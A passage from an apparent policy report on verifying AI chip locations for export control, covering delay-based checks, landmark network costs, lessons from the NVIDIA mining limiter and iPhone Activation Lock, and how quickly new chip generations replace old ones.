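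The harder problem is that Tee and Happel's program is slow. It takes about 2.9 seconds to run, and a location check has to subtract that time to find how long the signal spent travelling. A 1 per cent error in the running time is 29 ms, which changes the estimated distance by 2,900 km. To keep the uncertainty below 1,000 km, the regulator would have to know the running time to within 10 ms, or about 0.3 per cent.

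An owner could also exploit the running time. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur forwarded the challenge to the real chip in Shanghai, the detour would add at least 7,500 km, which takes about 38 ms in fibre. Making the program run 2 per cent faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would save 58 ms and hide the detour. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and call for repeated attempts to break the method. Their trial tested the chips' identity but not their location.

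Registration would also take time, because each challenge needs a seed whose fingerprint the regulator has already recorded. A chip that answered one challenge a day for five years would need 1,826 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the trial, measuring the fingerprints would take nearly 12 hours per chip. Weekly challenges would reduce this to under two hours.

Tee and Happel would measure each chip's fingerprint before sale. For a chip already in use, someone would first have to establish which chip it was, perhaps through attestation while the device key was still secure. The fingerprint could then protect against a later theft of the key, but it could not help with a chip that a smuggler had already moved.

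### What a landmark network would cost

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, assuming several dozen landmark servers at most. In a footnote, it gave very tentative costs of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those rates, 40 servers would cost about $300,000 to $900,000 over three years, which is within the $1 million estimate.

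A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Both the number of servers and the price of each are several times higher than in the earlier estimate. The difference may be partly due to how precisely the system has to locate chips. A few dozen landmarks might be enough to show that most chips are far from China or Russia, but locating a chip to within about 100 km takes a denser network. The unsigned design document cites research that reached this precision with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

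Renting existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, could reduce the cost. Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the value of the chips. It would buy about 420 H100s at $30,000 each. These estimates mainly cover the servers. Someone would also have to keep a register of chips, help owners connect to the landmarks and investigate chips that fail the location check.

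*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious, describing the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". CSET compared methods by their accuracy, their security, how easily a regulator can repeat the check, and whether the regulator can verify the result. It preferred delay-based checks to other ways of locating chips remotely and to video or mail-in inspections. Delay-based checks become cheaper per chip as the number of chips grows, but they cannot settle a case alone, so CSET would add physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

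CSET expects such a system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings, which it thinks earlier discussion has neglected. It wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, so that chips don't drop out of the system when they are resold. It also recommends that an independent organisation certified by the US export control agency run the landmarks, so that nobody with an interest in the outcome controls the measurements.

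### Chips that do not answer

Every method tried so far needs the chip's owner to cooperate. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that an owner can cut the power, refuse to run the program or block the landmarks.

A chip that does not reply can still be a lead if the regulator has a register of chips and expects each one to report. But many chips will be silent for innocent reasons, such as repairs, storage or a badly configured firewall. If a register covered a million chips and 1 per cent were silent for such reasons, investigators would have to distinguish 10,000 innocent cases from any smuggled chips. Repeated measurements help to correct a misleadingly slow reply, but they do not help when a chip never replies.

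Some legitimate data centres keep their chips off the internet for security. For these sites, the CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits and certifications by trusted American companies instead. Both could work, but they lose the main advantage of a remote check, which is that nobody has to visit the site or trust the owner's word.

None of the trials has yet faced a determined opponent. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month plan in which an independent team would try to defeat the system on 16 H100s in a working data centre. One goal is to detect when someone moves the chips without permission. Lucid plans to publish the failures as well as the successes. But its design adds a management module and a network card to each server, so a good result would not show that software or firmware alone is secure. Lucid also accepts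 that the system cannot verify undeclared chips.

The case of the Malaysian shell company that CNAS described shows how much depends on the chips' owner. If the company had been required to run a location check, its 2,400 chips would have passed while they were in the local data centre. After the move to China, the replies would have become too slow or stopped, and investigators could have started looking for the company much sooner. The chips would still have worked, because none of the location checks tried so far can turn a chip off.

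## What happened when earlier safeguards were sent to devices already sold

None of the trials of location checks involved an owner who wanted the check to fail, but some owners have wanted safeguards on other products to fail. NVIDIA slowed graphics cards to deter cryptocurrency miners, and Apple made stolen iPhones much harder to reuse. Intel's fixes for flaws in its processors faced less resistance, but they show how widely an update can be installed when almost everyone wants it.

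### NVIDIA's mining limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that NVIDIA had designed for video games. Those mining Ethereum used the cards to make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half.

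NVIDIA never applied the limit to cards it had already sold. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that the company confirmed this when it announced the limit. Older cards in the same family would run the same driver, so NVIDIA could presumably have slowed them too. PC Gamer's writer thought doing so would have been unfair to people who had bought the cards for mining, and might have had legal repercussions.

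NVIDIA meant the limit to be hard to remove. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an NVIDIA spokesman on the "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The limit lasted less than a month, because in March NVIDIA released a developer driver, version 470.05, that left out part of the limiter. The card accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. NVIDIA withdrew the download, but copies were already circulating and the driver had no expiry date.

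The mistake did not lift the restriction for every miner. The driver was for Windows, while large mining companies mostly used Linux. Some of NVIDIA's other checks also still worked, including one for the narrow data connections common in mining machines.

NVIDIA's repair covered only new cards, so someone who had bought a card in February could keep using it with the faulty driver indefinitely. According to NVIDIA, RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 required driver 466.27, which had an updated limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guesses that NVIDIA burned a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would reject older firmware, and that the newer firmware then rejected older drivers. According to Vortez's *Crypto Throttling Returns To NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30-Series*, the revised cards were also understood to use a new variant of the chip.

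The faulty driver, 470.05, has a higher version number than the corrected one, 466.27, because NVIDIA was developing two series of drivers at once. A card whose rollback protection only compared these numbers would have accepted the faulty driver as the newer of the two. Firmware with a safeguard therefore needs a separate security version number that goes up with every fix.

In late May, NVIDIA extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards customers already had would again be exempt, and that the new ones would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label. By the end of NVIDIA's 2022 financial year, nearly all its Ampere-generation desktop cards shipped with the limit, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

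This second version took longer to defeat. NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, recovered about 70 per cent of the full hash rate in August 2021, roughly three months after the revised cards arrived. In May 2022 it unlocked the full rate on all but two models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). An independent test of an RTX 3080 Ti card measured 117 million guesses per second, up from between 85 and 88 million.

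Some miners got around the limit without breaking it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that they could use a card's full mining performance by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time. The limiter had to recognise one kind of work, and miners could change what that work looked like. Firmware that blocked AI training but allowed other uses would have the same weakness. Petrie's offline licensing design would avoid it because it meters all use of the chip.

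A later driver restored the mining limit, cutting one RTX 3060 from 46 million guesses per second to 25 million. But Guru3D's *NVIDIA Re-Enables LHR On Its Graphics Cards With New Driver* points out that miners could stay on an older driver that left the card unlocked. In 2022, hackers who had stolen NVIDIA's data demanded that it remove the limit, and Forkast reports that they tried to sell what they claimed was an unlocking driver. NVIDIA dropped the limit that October, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining.

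It is hard to tell whether the limiter got more cards to gamers. NVIDIA said it had limited visibility into how much mining affected demand. The case is more informative as a test of security, and it suggests that a limit on an AI chip would also come under attack. Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. An H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts five years must earn more than $16 a day to cover its price, so its owner would lose more if the chip stopped working.

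On the other hand, NiceHash could openly offer one piece of software for download to a mass market of miners. Smugglers of AI chips would have fewer people to share the cost of an attack with. They would also have good reason to keep a successful attack secret, whereas NiceHash advertised its success, which alerted NVIDIA that the limiter had failed.

### Activation Lock on the iPhone

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013 as part of iOS 7, a free software update for the iPhone 4 and later models. Once the owner has turned on the lock, anyone who erases the phone needs the owner's Apple password to set it up again. The phone must contact Apple's servers before it will work, and the servers still have it registered to the owner.

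Apple announced that more than 200 million phones, tablets and music players were running iOS 7 within five days of its release. Most people probably installed it for its new design and other features, and got Activation Lock along with them. They still had to turn on Find My iPhone for the lock to work. According to PYMNTS (2015), Apple turned the lock on by default a year later, with iOS 8.

Thefts fell in several cities. In the 12 months after the lock arrived, the number of stolen iPhones dropped by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York, according to figures that officials gave to the press and Fortune (2015) reported. The counts that SFBay published for San Francisco, which compare calendar years, make it possible to separate iPhones from other smartphones:

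| Robberies in San Francisco | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | 1,559 | 936 | −40% |
| Other smartphones | 809 | 792 | −2% |
| All smartphones | 2,368 | 1,728 | −27% |

Almost the entire fall came from iPhones, which is consistent with the lock deterring thieves. But Williams reports in *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* that robberies and thefts of all kinds in the city also fell by 22 per cent over the same period. If iPhone robberies had fallen by the same percentage, there would have been about 1,216 in 2014, or 280 more than there were. If they had changed at the same rate as robberies of other smartphones, there would have been about 590 more than there were. The lock may therefore have prevented about 280 to 590 iPhone robberies that year, or a number outside that range if something else changed for iPhones in particular.

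Other smartphones are an imperfect comparison because thieves may have switched to them. In early figures for San Francisco, iPhone thefts fell 38 per cent while Samsung thefts rose 12 per cent. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) objected that similar charts from New York's attorney general gave percentages but not the number of thefts. A large percentage rise from a small base might involve few phones. The annual counts suggest that any switching in San Francisco was limited, since the total fell by 640. Samsung also added its own lock in April 2014, which makes the comparison less reliable.

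Results elsewhere varied. Smartphone thefts in London fell by half according to Fortune, or by 40 per cent in a year according to Williams, who counted only thefts from people. A Wall Street Journal review, cited by Priezkalns in *Smartphone 'Kill Switch' Is No Cure for Crime*, found that iPhone thefts rose by 32 per cent in Seattle. It also found that thefts fell in Austin, Oakland and San Francisco over the first six months. Many of the most favourable numbers came from officials campaigning for laws to make such locks compulsory.

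In Britain, the Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) looked at individual phone models, using every phone theft reported to London's main police force from August 2012 to January 2014. The Behavioural Insights Team, which co-wrote it, said the paper was the first to measure the benefit of manufacturers' security features. Its data end about four months after iOS 7 came out, too soon to show much about lasting effects. The Behavioural Insights Team later found that reported phone thefts in London were about 20 per cent lower in 2015 than in 2014, but by then several manufacturers had added locks.

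Activation Lock is the best evidence that an update can add a useful restriction to devices already sold. Priezkalns notes that thieves could reinstall software on some locked phones or sell them for parts. But the lock only had to lower the price of a stolen phone enough to make robbery less attractive. Ansari uses the same reasoning to argue for imperfect chip safeguards.

The iPhone's owner, though, was the victim of the crime. A cloud company might welcome a similar lock to protect its chips from theft, but the lock would not stop a smuggler like the Malaysian shell company, which was the registered owner of its chips and would have had the password. An AI chip can also do valuable work without going online, whereas a wiped iPhone is of little use until Apple's servers activate it.

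### The processor fixes of 2018

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws that could let one program read another's secrets. The flaws were in the circuits of processors from Intel and other companies, so no update could remove them. Software makers changed their operating systems to work around them. For part of Spectre, Intel also had to change its microcode, the firmware that controls how a processor carries out instructions.

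A computer can get new Intel microcode from a firmware update that its maker supplies and its owner installs, or from the operating system, which loads the microcode each time the machine starts. Microsoft began offering Intel's new microcode through Windows in March 2018, so many owners did not need a separate firmware update. On NVIDIA's H100, the driver similarly supplies some of the firmware at start-up.

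After installing Intel's first microcode update, some computers began restarting unexpectedly, and on 22 January Intel told computer makers and customers to stop installing it. By mid-March, Intel had released corrected microcode for every processor it had launched in the previous five years. It did not say how many machines had installed the corrected version, and the number is probably unknowable because so many companies and home users control their own updates.

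In April, Intel cancelled planned microcode updates for several older processor families, most of which dated from about 2007 to 2011. Intel said that the fix was impractical on some designs, that few software makers still supported the processors, and that many of the machines were in closed systems, where they faced less danger. A manufacturer asked to add a safeguard to old AI chips could give similar reasons. For example, the safeguard might be impractical on an Ampere chip, which lacks Hopper's attestation.

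The fixes also slowed computers, especially older ones. Microsoft expected slowdowns of less than 10 per cent on Windows 10 computers with processors from 2016 or later, and larger ones on computers from 2015 or earlier. Servers that moved a lot of data could also slow down noticeably. Microsoft therefore left the fixes off by default on Windows Server and told administrators to weigh security against performance for each machine. Administrators had to turn on the protection separately from installing the update, so a count of installations would have overstated how many servers were protected.

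Intel then built protections against Meltdown and part of Spectre into new processors, the first of which it planned to ship later in 2018. In the meantime, updates partially protected older machines but slowed them down. Firmware licences could similarly provide partial protection while AI chips with stronger safeguards are being developed, but owners would cooperate much less. Even though nearly every owner wanted protection from Spectre, many hesitated to install the updates because of the slowdown.

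### Who updates the chips in a data centre

Owners of Dell's AI servers install firmware themselves, as NVIDIA's customers do. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page, which uses the H100 as an example, they search for their GPU model and find the right file. When a cloud company owns the server, its staff install the firmware, and a customer who rents the chip normally has no say. A regulator would therefore deal with far fewer people than Apple or Microsoft did, though it would need server makers such as Dell to pass the firmware on.

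Downtime should not be a serious obstacle. According to NVIDIA, updating the main trays and network cards in an H100 server takes about two hours. An operator with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, taking 250 servers offline at a time, would need 50 two-hour rounds, or a little over four days of continuous work. Each server would lose about 0.02 per cent of a year's computing time. In practice, the operator would also test the firmware on a few machines first and wait for long jobs to reach a convenient stopping point.

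Large operators already interrupt training to update firmware. Planned maintenance, such as firmware upgrades and configuration changes, caused 47 of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run. The chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

No public figures appear to exist on how quickly fleets of AI chips are updated to new firmware. The Llama 3 training run shows that a company with skilled staff can update often, but smaller operators may go years without updating the firmware on a stable server. NVIDIA's attestation service could in principle show how common each firmware version is among the chips that use it, but that sample would exclude Ampere chips and chips whose owners never request attestation.

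### Protections that researchers have broken

Research from 2024 and 2025 supports CNAS's doubts about how well commercial chip protections would withstand physical attack. In 2024, academic researchers with physical access to a server broke the confidential computing on AMD's processors, and AMD responded with a firmware update. In 2025, researchers bypassed that update and also broke the equivalent protection on Intel's processors. Another team that year showed that such a break could undermine trust in the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips.

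Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 findings by saying that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nertney's account of the H100 similarly excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

Some flaws cannot be fixed by any update. In 2018, researchers disclosed such a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in Nintendo's Switch console. Only newly made consoles got a correction, and those already sold remained vulnerable. A similar flaw in an AI chip's root of trust would leave every chip of that design vulnerable until its owner retired it.

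The theft of a device key would be just as permanent, since a new key would need a new chip. NVIDIA could revoke the stolen key's certificate, but only if someone discovered the theft.

### What separated success from failure

Whether a safeguard worked seems to have depended more on the owner's interests than on the quality of the engineering. Activation Lock had known weaknesses, but iPhone owners did not want to exploit them. The mining limiter was protected by signed drivers, several separate checks and a revised chip, yet graphics card owners paid for software to defeat it. Some AI chip owners would want a safeguard and others would want to defeat it, so a high rate of installation among cloud companies would be weak evidence of how well it worked against smuggling.

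A company can bundle an unpopular feature with one that users want. Apple put its lock into a major new version of iOS, and NVIDIA already requires newer H100 firmware for eight-chip confidential computing. If that firmware also contained a location check, turned on by default, many owners would probably install it without much thought. But if they felt that NVIDIA had tricked them, they might refuse later updates and miss security fixes.

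The mining limiter also shows that keeping keys secret is only part of a secure signing process, since NVIDIA itself signed the wrong file when it made driver 470.05. The same mistake with firmware for AI chips could be much worse, because one signed version without a licence check would run on every chip whose rollback counter still allowed it. To limit the damage, developer versions could expire after a few weeks or run only on named test chips. Each release could also need a second organisation's signature, as proposed in flexHEG designs, which would give someone outside the company a chance to notice the missing check.

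Part of Apple's safeguard ran on Apple's own servers, so the company could fix faults there without asking a thief to install anything. NVIDIA's limiter ran entirely on the miner's machine, so a miner who had found a way around it could keep using it by refusing every later driver. Expiring licences would put a regulator closer to Apple's position, but only once the owner had agreed to install the licensing firmware.

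## How fast new generations displace old ones

A safeguard that needs new circuits spreads only as fast as owners buy the chips that contain it. The speed depends more on how many new chips owners add than on when they discard old ones, because the installed stock (the total computing power of AI chips in use) has been growing quickly.

### NVIDIA's generations since 2019

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has estimated how much computing power each generation of NVIDIA chips provided up to the end of 2024. It started from data centres whose chips are publicly known, which account for about a fifth of NVIDIA's sales, then scaled up the results using the company's revenue. The last two columns are in units of 10^20 operations per second.

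| End of | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Power of Ampere chips | Power of all NVIDIA chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 96% | | | | 0.5 |
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 33% | 66% | | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% | 8.8 | 14 |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% | 8.2 | 39 |

Hopper chips first appear in early 2023, with 3 per cent of NVIDIA's installed computing power. Ampere and Hopper each took about five quarters from their first appearance to pass half of the total.

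Ampere's share fell from 87 to 21 per cent in two years, but its total computing power was slightly higher at the end than at the start. Most Ampere chips were apparently still running, but Hopper chips provided more computing power in total. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because Epoch AI had little data on retired chips. It recorded upgrades at individual data centres where it knew of them, and otherwise assumed that chips last five years on average. If they last longer, even more Ampere chips were still in use.

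Blackwell chips reached data centres too late for that series. For them, the best evidence is a second dataset, in which Epoch AI estimates sales of each chip model. Adding up its figures for NVIDIA from the start of 2022 to October 2025 gives:

| Generation | Chips sold | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 1.0 million | 11% | 3% |
| Hopper | 5.9 million | 62% | 41% |
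| Blackwell | 2.5 million | 27% | 56% |

The totals include the weaker versions that NVIDIA made for China, but not the Ampere chips it sold before 2022. Computing power here is in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. A Blackwell chip therefore counts as about 2.5 and an A100 as about 0.3.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put sales outside China by October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI's own model estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Huang's numbers would raise Blackwell's share of the computing power from 56 per cent to about 62. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Hopper would make up slightly over a third of the combined Hopper and Blackwell stock by the end of 2025. That fits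 the sales data, since nearly everything NVIDIA was selling by then was Blackwell.

The world's AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026. As a rough projection, if the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips grew at that rate from October 2025 and all the additions were Blackwell chips, Blackwell's share would have reached about 83 per cent by October 2026. If the total only doubled, the share would be 78 per cent. Rubin would hardly have counted yet, because NVIDIA had only recently begun shipping it and, Epoch AI notes, had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

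### Why the share by chip count lags

Blackwell supplied more than half of the computing power with about a quarter of the chips because each Blackwell chip is much faster than an older one. If there are 1,000 old chips and each new chip does the work of 2.5 old ones, 400 new chips match the old ones' computing power while making up 29 per cent of all chips. When the new chips supply 90 per cent of the computing power, they make up only 78 per cent of all chips.

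Computing power is a better measure than the number of chips for estimating how much AI training escapes a safeguard. The number of chips matters more to an inspector, who has to find each one, or to a regulator that keeps a register of them. The two measures differ most for the H20, a heavily slowed Hopper chip that NVIDIA designed for China. It made up about 16 per cent of the NVIDIA chips sold between 2022 and October 2025 but only 2 per cent of their computing power.

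### A simple model of replacement

Suppose every chip sold from today has a new safeguard and no earlier chip does. Call today's stock 1. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year, its size after *t* years is *g*^*t*. As long as no old chips retire, they still provide 1, so their share is 1/*g*^*t*. The share of the stock with the safeguard is therefore

1 − *g*^(−*t*).

The table gives this share under recent growth, in a severe slump, and when owners buy the same amount of computing power each year.

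| Growth of the stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times a year | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| Purchases stay at the past year's level | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| 1.3 times a year | 23% | 41% | 54% |

If the total computing power of AI chips grows to 2.6 times its size in a year, chips bought that year provide 62 per cent of it. For growth to slow to 1.3 times the next year, purchases would have to fall by about half. New chips would provide half of the computing power after about nine months at the recent rate of 2.6 times a year, but only after more than two and a half years at 1.3 times.

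The spread of attestation, which NVIDIA introduced with Hopper, provides a test of the model. The first Hopper chips shipped around October 2022. Three years later, Hopper and Blackwell accounted for 97 per cent of the computing power NVIDIA had sold since the start of 2022. If all the Ampere and Volta chips in the older series were still running, the share would be about 92 per cent. The model also predicts 92 per cent after three years if the stock grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, Epoch AI's long-run rate for NVIDIA.

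The model is less accurate in the first year because manufacturers keep selling the old generation for a while. At the end of 2024, Blackwell chips made up 11 per cent of the computing power NVIDIA had sold since 2022. By October 2025, that total was 2.4 times as large. Blackwell's share would have reached 63 per cent if NVIDIA had sold only Blackwell chips in between, but it also sold Hopper chips with the computing power of nearly 800,000 H100s, so the share was 56 per cent.

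Chipmakers might be able to add a safeguard partway through a generation. NVIDIA releases improved versions of its chips mid-generation, such as the B300, which first shipped in mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300 soon accounted for most of the computing power NVIDIA sold. Whether NVIDIA could add a safeguard in such a revision would depend on how much of the chip it had to redesign.

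### Combining an update with new chips

Firmware can cover part of the existing stock while new chips arrive. Take the stock at the end of 2024, when Hopper provided 77 per cent of NVIDIA's computing power. Suppose NVIDIA released an update for Hopper alone, and owners of 60 per cent of that power installed it. Coverage would be

0.77 × 0.60 = 0.46,

or 46 per cent at once. If every new chip also had the safeguard and the stock grew 2.3 times in the next year, there would be 1.3 units of new, covered power for each unit of old power. Coverage would then be

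(0.46 + 1.3) / 2.3 = 0.77.

More generally, if an update covers a share *c* at the start, coverage after *t* years is 1 − (1 − *c*) × *g*^(−*t*). The table compares the results with and without the update.

| Years later | New chips only, *g* = 2.3 | With update, *g* = 2.3 | New chips only, *g* = 1.3 | With update, *g* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| 1 | 57% | 77% | 23% | 59% |
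| 2 | 81% | 90% | 41% | 68% |
| 3 | 92% | 96% | 54% | 76% |

At the faster growth rate, the firmware update adds 20 percentage points after one year but only 4 after three. In a slump, it still adds 21 points after three years. An update therefore helps more when new chips arrive slowly.

The example assumes that new chips have the safeguard from the first day. That is plausible for firmware, which NVIDIA could install at the factory, but not for new circuits, which take years to design. If the design took two years and the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, the stock would be 5.3 times larger by the time the first protected chip went on sale. The Hopper update would then cover only 9 per cent of it. To keep coverage up in the meantime, NVIDIA would also have to release the update for Blackwell and put it on every chip it sold.

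The 60 per cent figure is only an illustration, but reaching it would take few decisions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Some of that power comes from Google's and Amazon's own chips, which an NVIDIA update would not reach. The other 40 per cent would probably include the chips of anyone who planned to evade the safeguard.

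### The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in safeguards would take 1 to 4 years to design and that new chips would take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. The ends of the second range match two medians from an Epoch AI analysis of how long chip designs stay in use for frontier training, so they are not a minimum and a maximum.

For each chip design, Epoch AI measured the time from the chip's release to the last known frontier model trained on it. It defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it was published. The median time was 2.7 years for all designs and 3.9 years for the five that were at least as new as NVIDIA's V100. Among those five, the time ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. With so few designs, one unusual chip could change the median noticeably.

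Petrie and Aarne count displacement time from the launch of the new generation, while Epoch AI counts from the release of the old one. This probably makes Petrie and Aarne's estimate too long. NVIDIA first shipped the A100 in June 2020. Even with the longest lifespan in the newer group, 4.5 years, the A100 would have left frontier training by the end of 2024, a little over two years after Hopper chips began shipping.

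Epoch AI's lifespan estimate may instead be too short. It left out any design used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, since that design's lifespan was not yet over. This could exclude the longest-lived chips, possibly including Hopper. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. However, NVIDIA now releases a new generation about once a year instead of every two or three years, and IFP expects this to shorten the time each generation spends in frontier training.

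The simple model also suggests that 2.7 to 3.9 years is a reasonable estimate of how long displacement takes while growth stays fast. If the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, new chips make up 90 per cent of it after 2.7 years and 96 per cent after 3.9 years. If the stock grows by a factor of only 1.3 each year, new chips make up 51 to 64 per cent of it over the same period. Reaching 90 per cent would then take almost nine years, or 10 to 13 years including design.

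The computing power that AI chip manufacturers sell each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Petrie and Aarne doubted that the trend could continue past 2030, because AI chips would begin to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

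AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes this memory as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. A shortage slows displacement because manufacturers can build fewer new chips, and owners who can't get new chips have more reason to keep old ones. IFP says Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity, so when supply is short, every Hopper chip made for China could mean fewer Blackwells for other buyers.

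Chip shipments were still growing in the third quarter of 2026 despite the shortage. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them that quarter. According to Epoch AI, that was about 65 per cent more chips than in the quarter before, with twice the computing power.

Those shipments came before AI-related shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, when, as Reuters reported, investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. A fall in share prices does not directly reduce chip sales, and companies had already placed many of their orders. But if financing became harder to get, owners might stop increasing their purchases. If purchases stayed at the past year's level, new chips would still make up half of the stock in about 20 months. Reaching 90 per cent would take nearly 15 years if no chips were retired.

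Many old chips would fail or retire well before then, so lifetimes matter much more when sales are flat. Epoch AI assumes an average lifetime of five years, which falls between the average times between failures in two systems. In a group of 18,688 NVIDIA chips in the Titan supercomputer, the average was 2.9 years per chip. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 268 failures related to AI chips, or about one every nine years per chip. A failure in either system did not necessarily ruin the chip, so real lifetimes could be longer than either figure.

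Epoch AI also assumed that chip lifetimes have a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A chip that was six months old when a protected generation launched would then have about a 16 per cent chance of having failed three years later, and an 84 per cent chance after six years. Failures would therefore remove few old chips in the first few years, when their share would shrink mainly because the total stock was growing, but would eventually remove most of them even in a slump. Changing the assumed average lifetime to three or nine years barely affected Epoch AI's estimate of growth.

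Owners may retire chips before they fail, especially if electricity is scarce. NVIDIA's B200 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100, so an operator who cannot get more power could roughly triple a site's computing by replacing its A100s with B200s. That would speed up displacement at large data centres, but the operator would probably sell the old chips instead of destroying them. Epoch AI estimates that second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total computing power of NVIDIA chips if owners keep chips for three years before selling them. The buyers may be smugglers or smaller companies that update firmware less often.

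### What the uncovered chips could still do

New chips with the safeguard reduce the share of chips without it, but not their number. The older chips can keep working until they fail, and even a small fraction of a very large stock can be useful.

Take 1 per cent of the Ampere stock at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 26,000 A100s. Their combined peak speed is 8.2 × 10^18 operations per second. A training run never reaches the peak because chips spend time waiting for data, so assume 40 per cent utilisation. A run of 10^26 operations would take

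10^26 / (0.4 × 8.2 × 10^18) ≈ 3.0 × 10^7 seconds,

or about a year. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to avoid runs longer than about nine months, but an owner with 4 per cent of the Ampere stock could finish in three months. So could someone with 1 per cent of the Hopper stock from the same date.

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If that continues, a fixed group of old chips will soon be too weak to train a leading model in a reasonable time. A treaty meant to stop anyone from going beyond the current frontier could therefore tolerate a small number of chips without safeguards. Those chips would be more dangerous if the treaty set a fixed limit, such as 10^26 operations, because they could be used to exceed it for as long as they worked.

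The owner would also have to gather thousands of chips and connect them. Remaining chips scattered across many universities and small companies could not easily support one large run. Smuggled chips are more worrying because the buyers may be working on the same project.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate is somewhat higher than those from CNAS and ChinaTalk, but Epoch AI notes that each median falls within the others' ranges. A tenth of Epoch AI's median, or 66,000 H100-equivalents, running together at 40 per cent utilisation, could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks.

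### Countries and manufacturers that lag behind

The rate at which new chips displace old ones in a given country can differ greatly from the worldwide average. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, so the average mostly reflects American purchases of the newest chips. If export rules limit a country to older generations, its stock will change much more slowly.

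China could receive more Hopper chips while the rest of the world moves to newer ones. According to Epoch AI, a January 2026 rule caps exports to China of the H200, a Hopper chip, at half of cumulative US sales. Bloomberg reports that this could allow up to 1 million chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Another million H200s would increase that total by about half, using a generation of chips that first shipped in 2022.

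If NVIDIA introduced a safeguard in Rubin or a later generation and the United States did not allow exports of those chips to China, hardware replacement would bring the safeguard to almost no chips there. A firmware update for Hopper could reach more chips, because NVIDIA could install it at the factory on newly exported H200s, although not on Hopper chips already in China.

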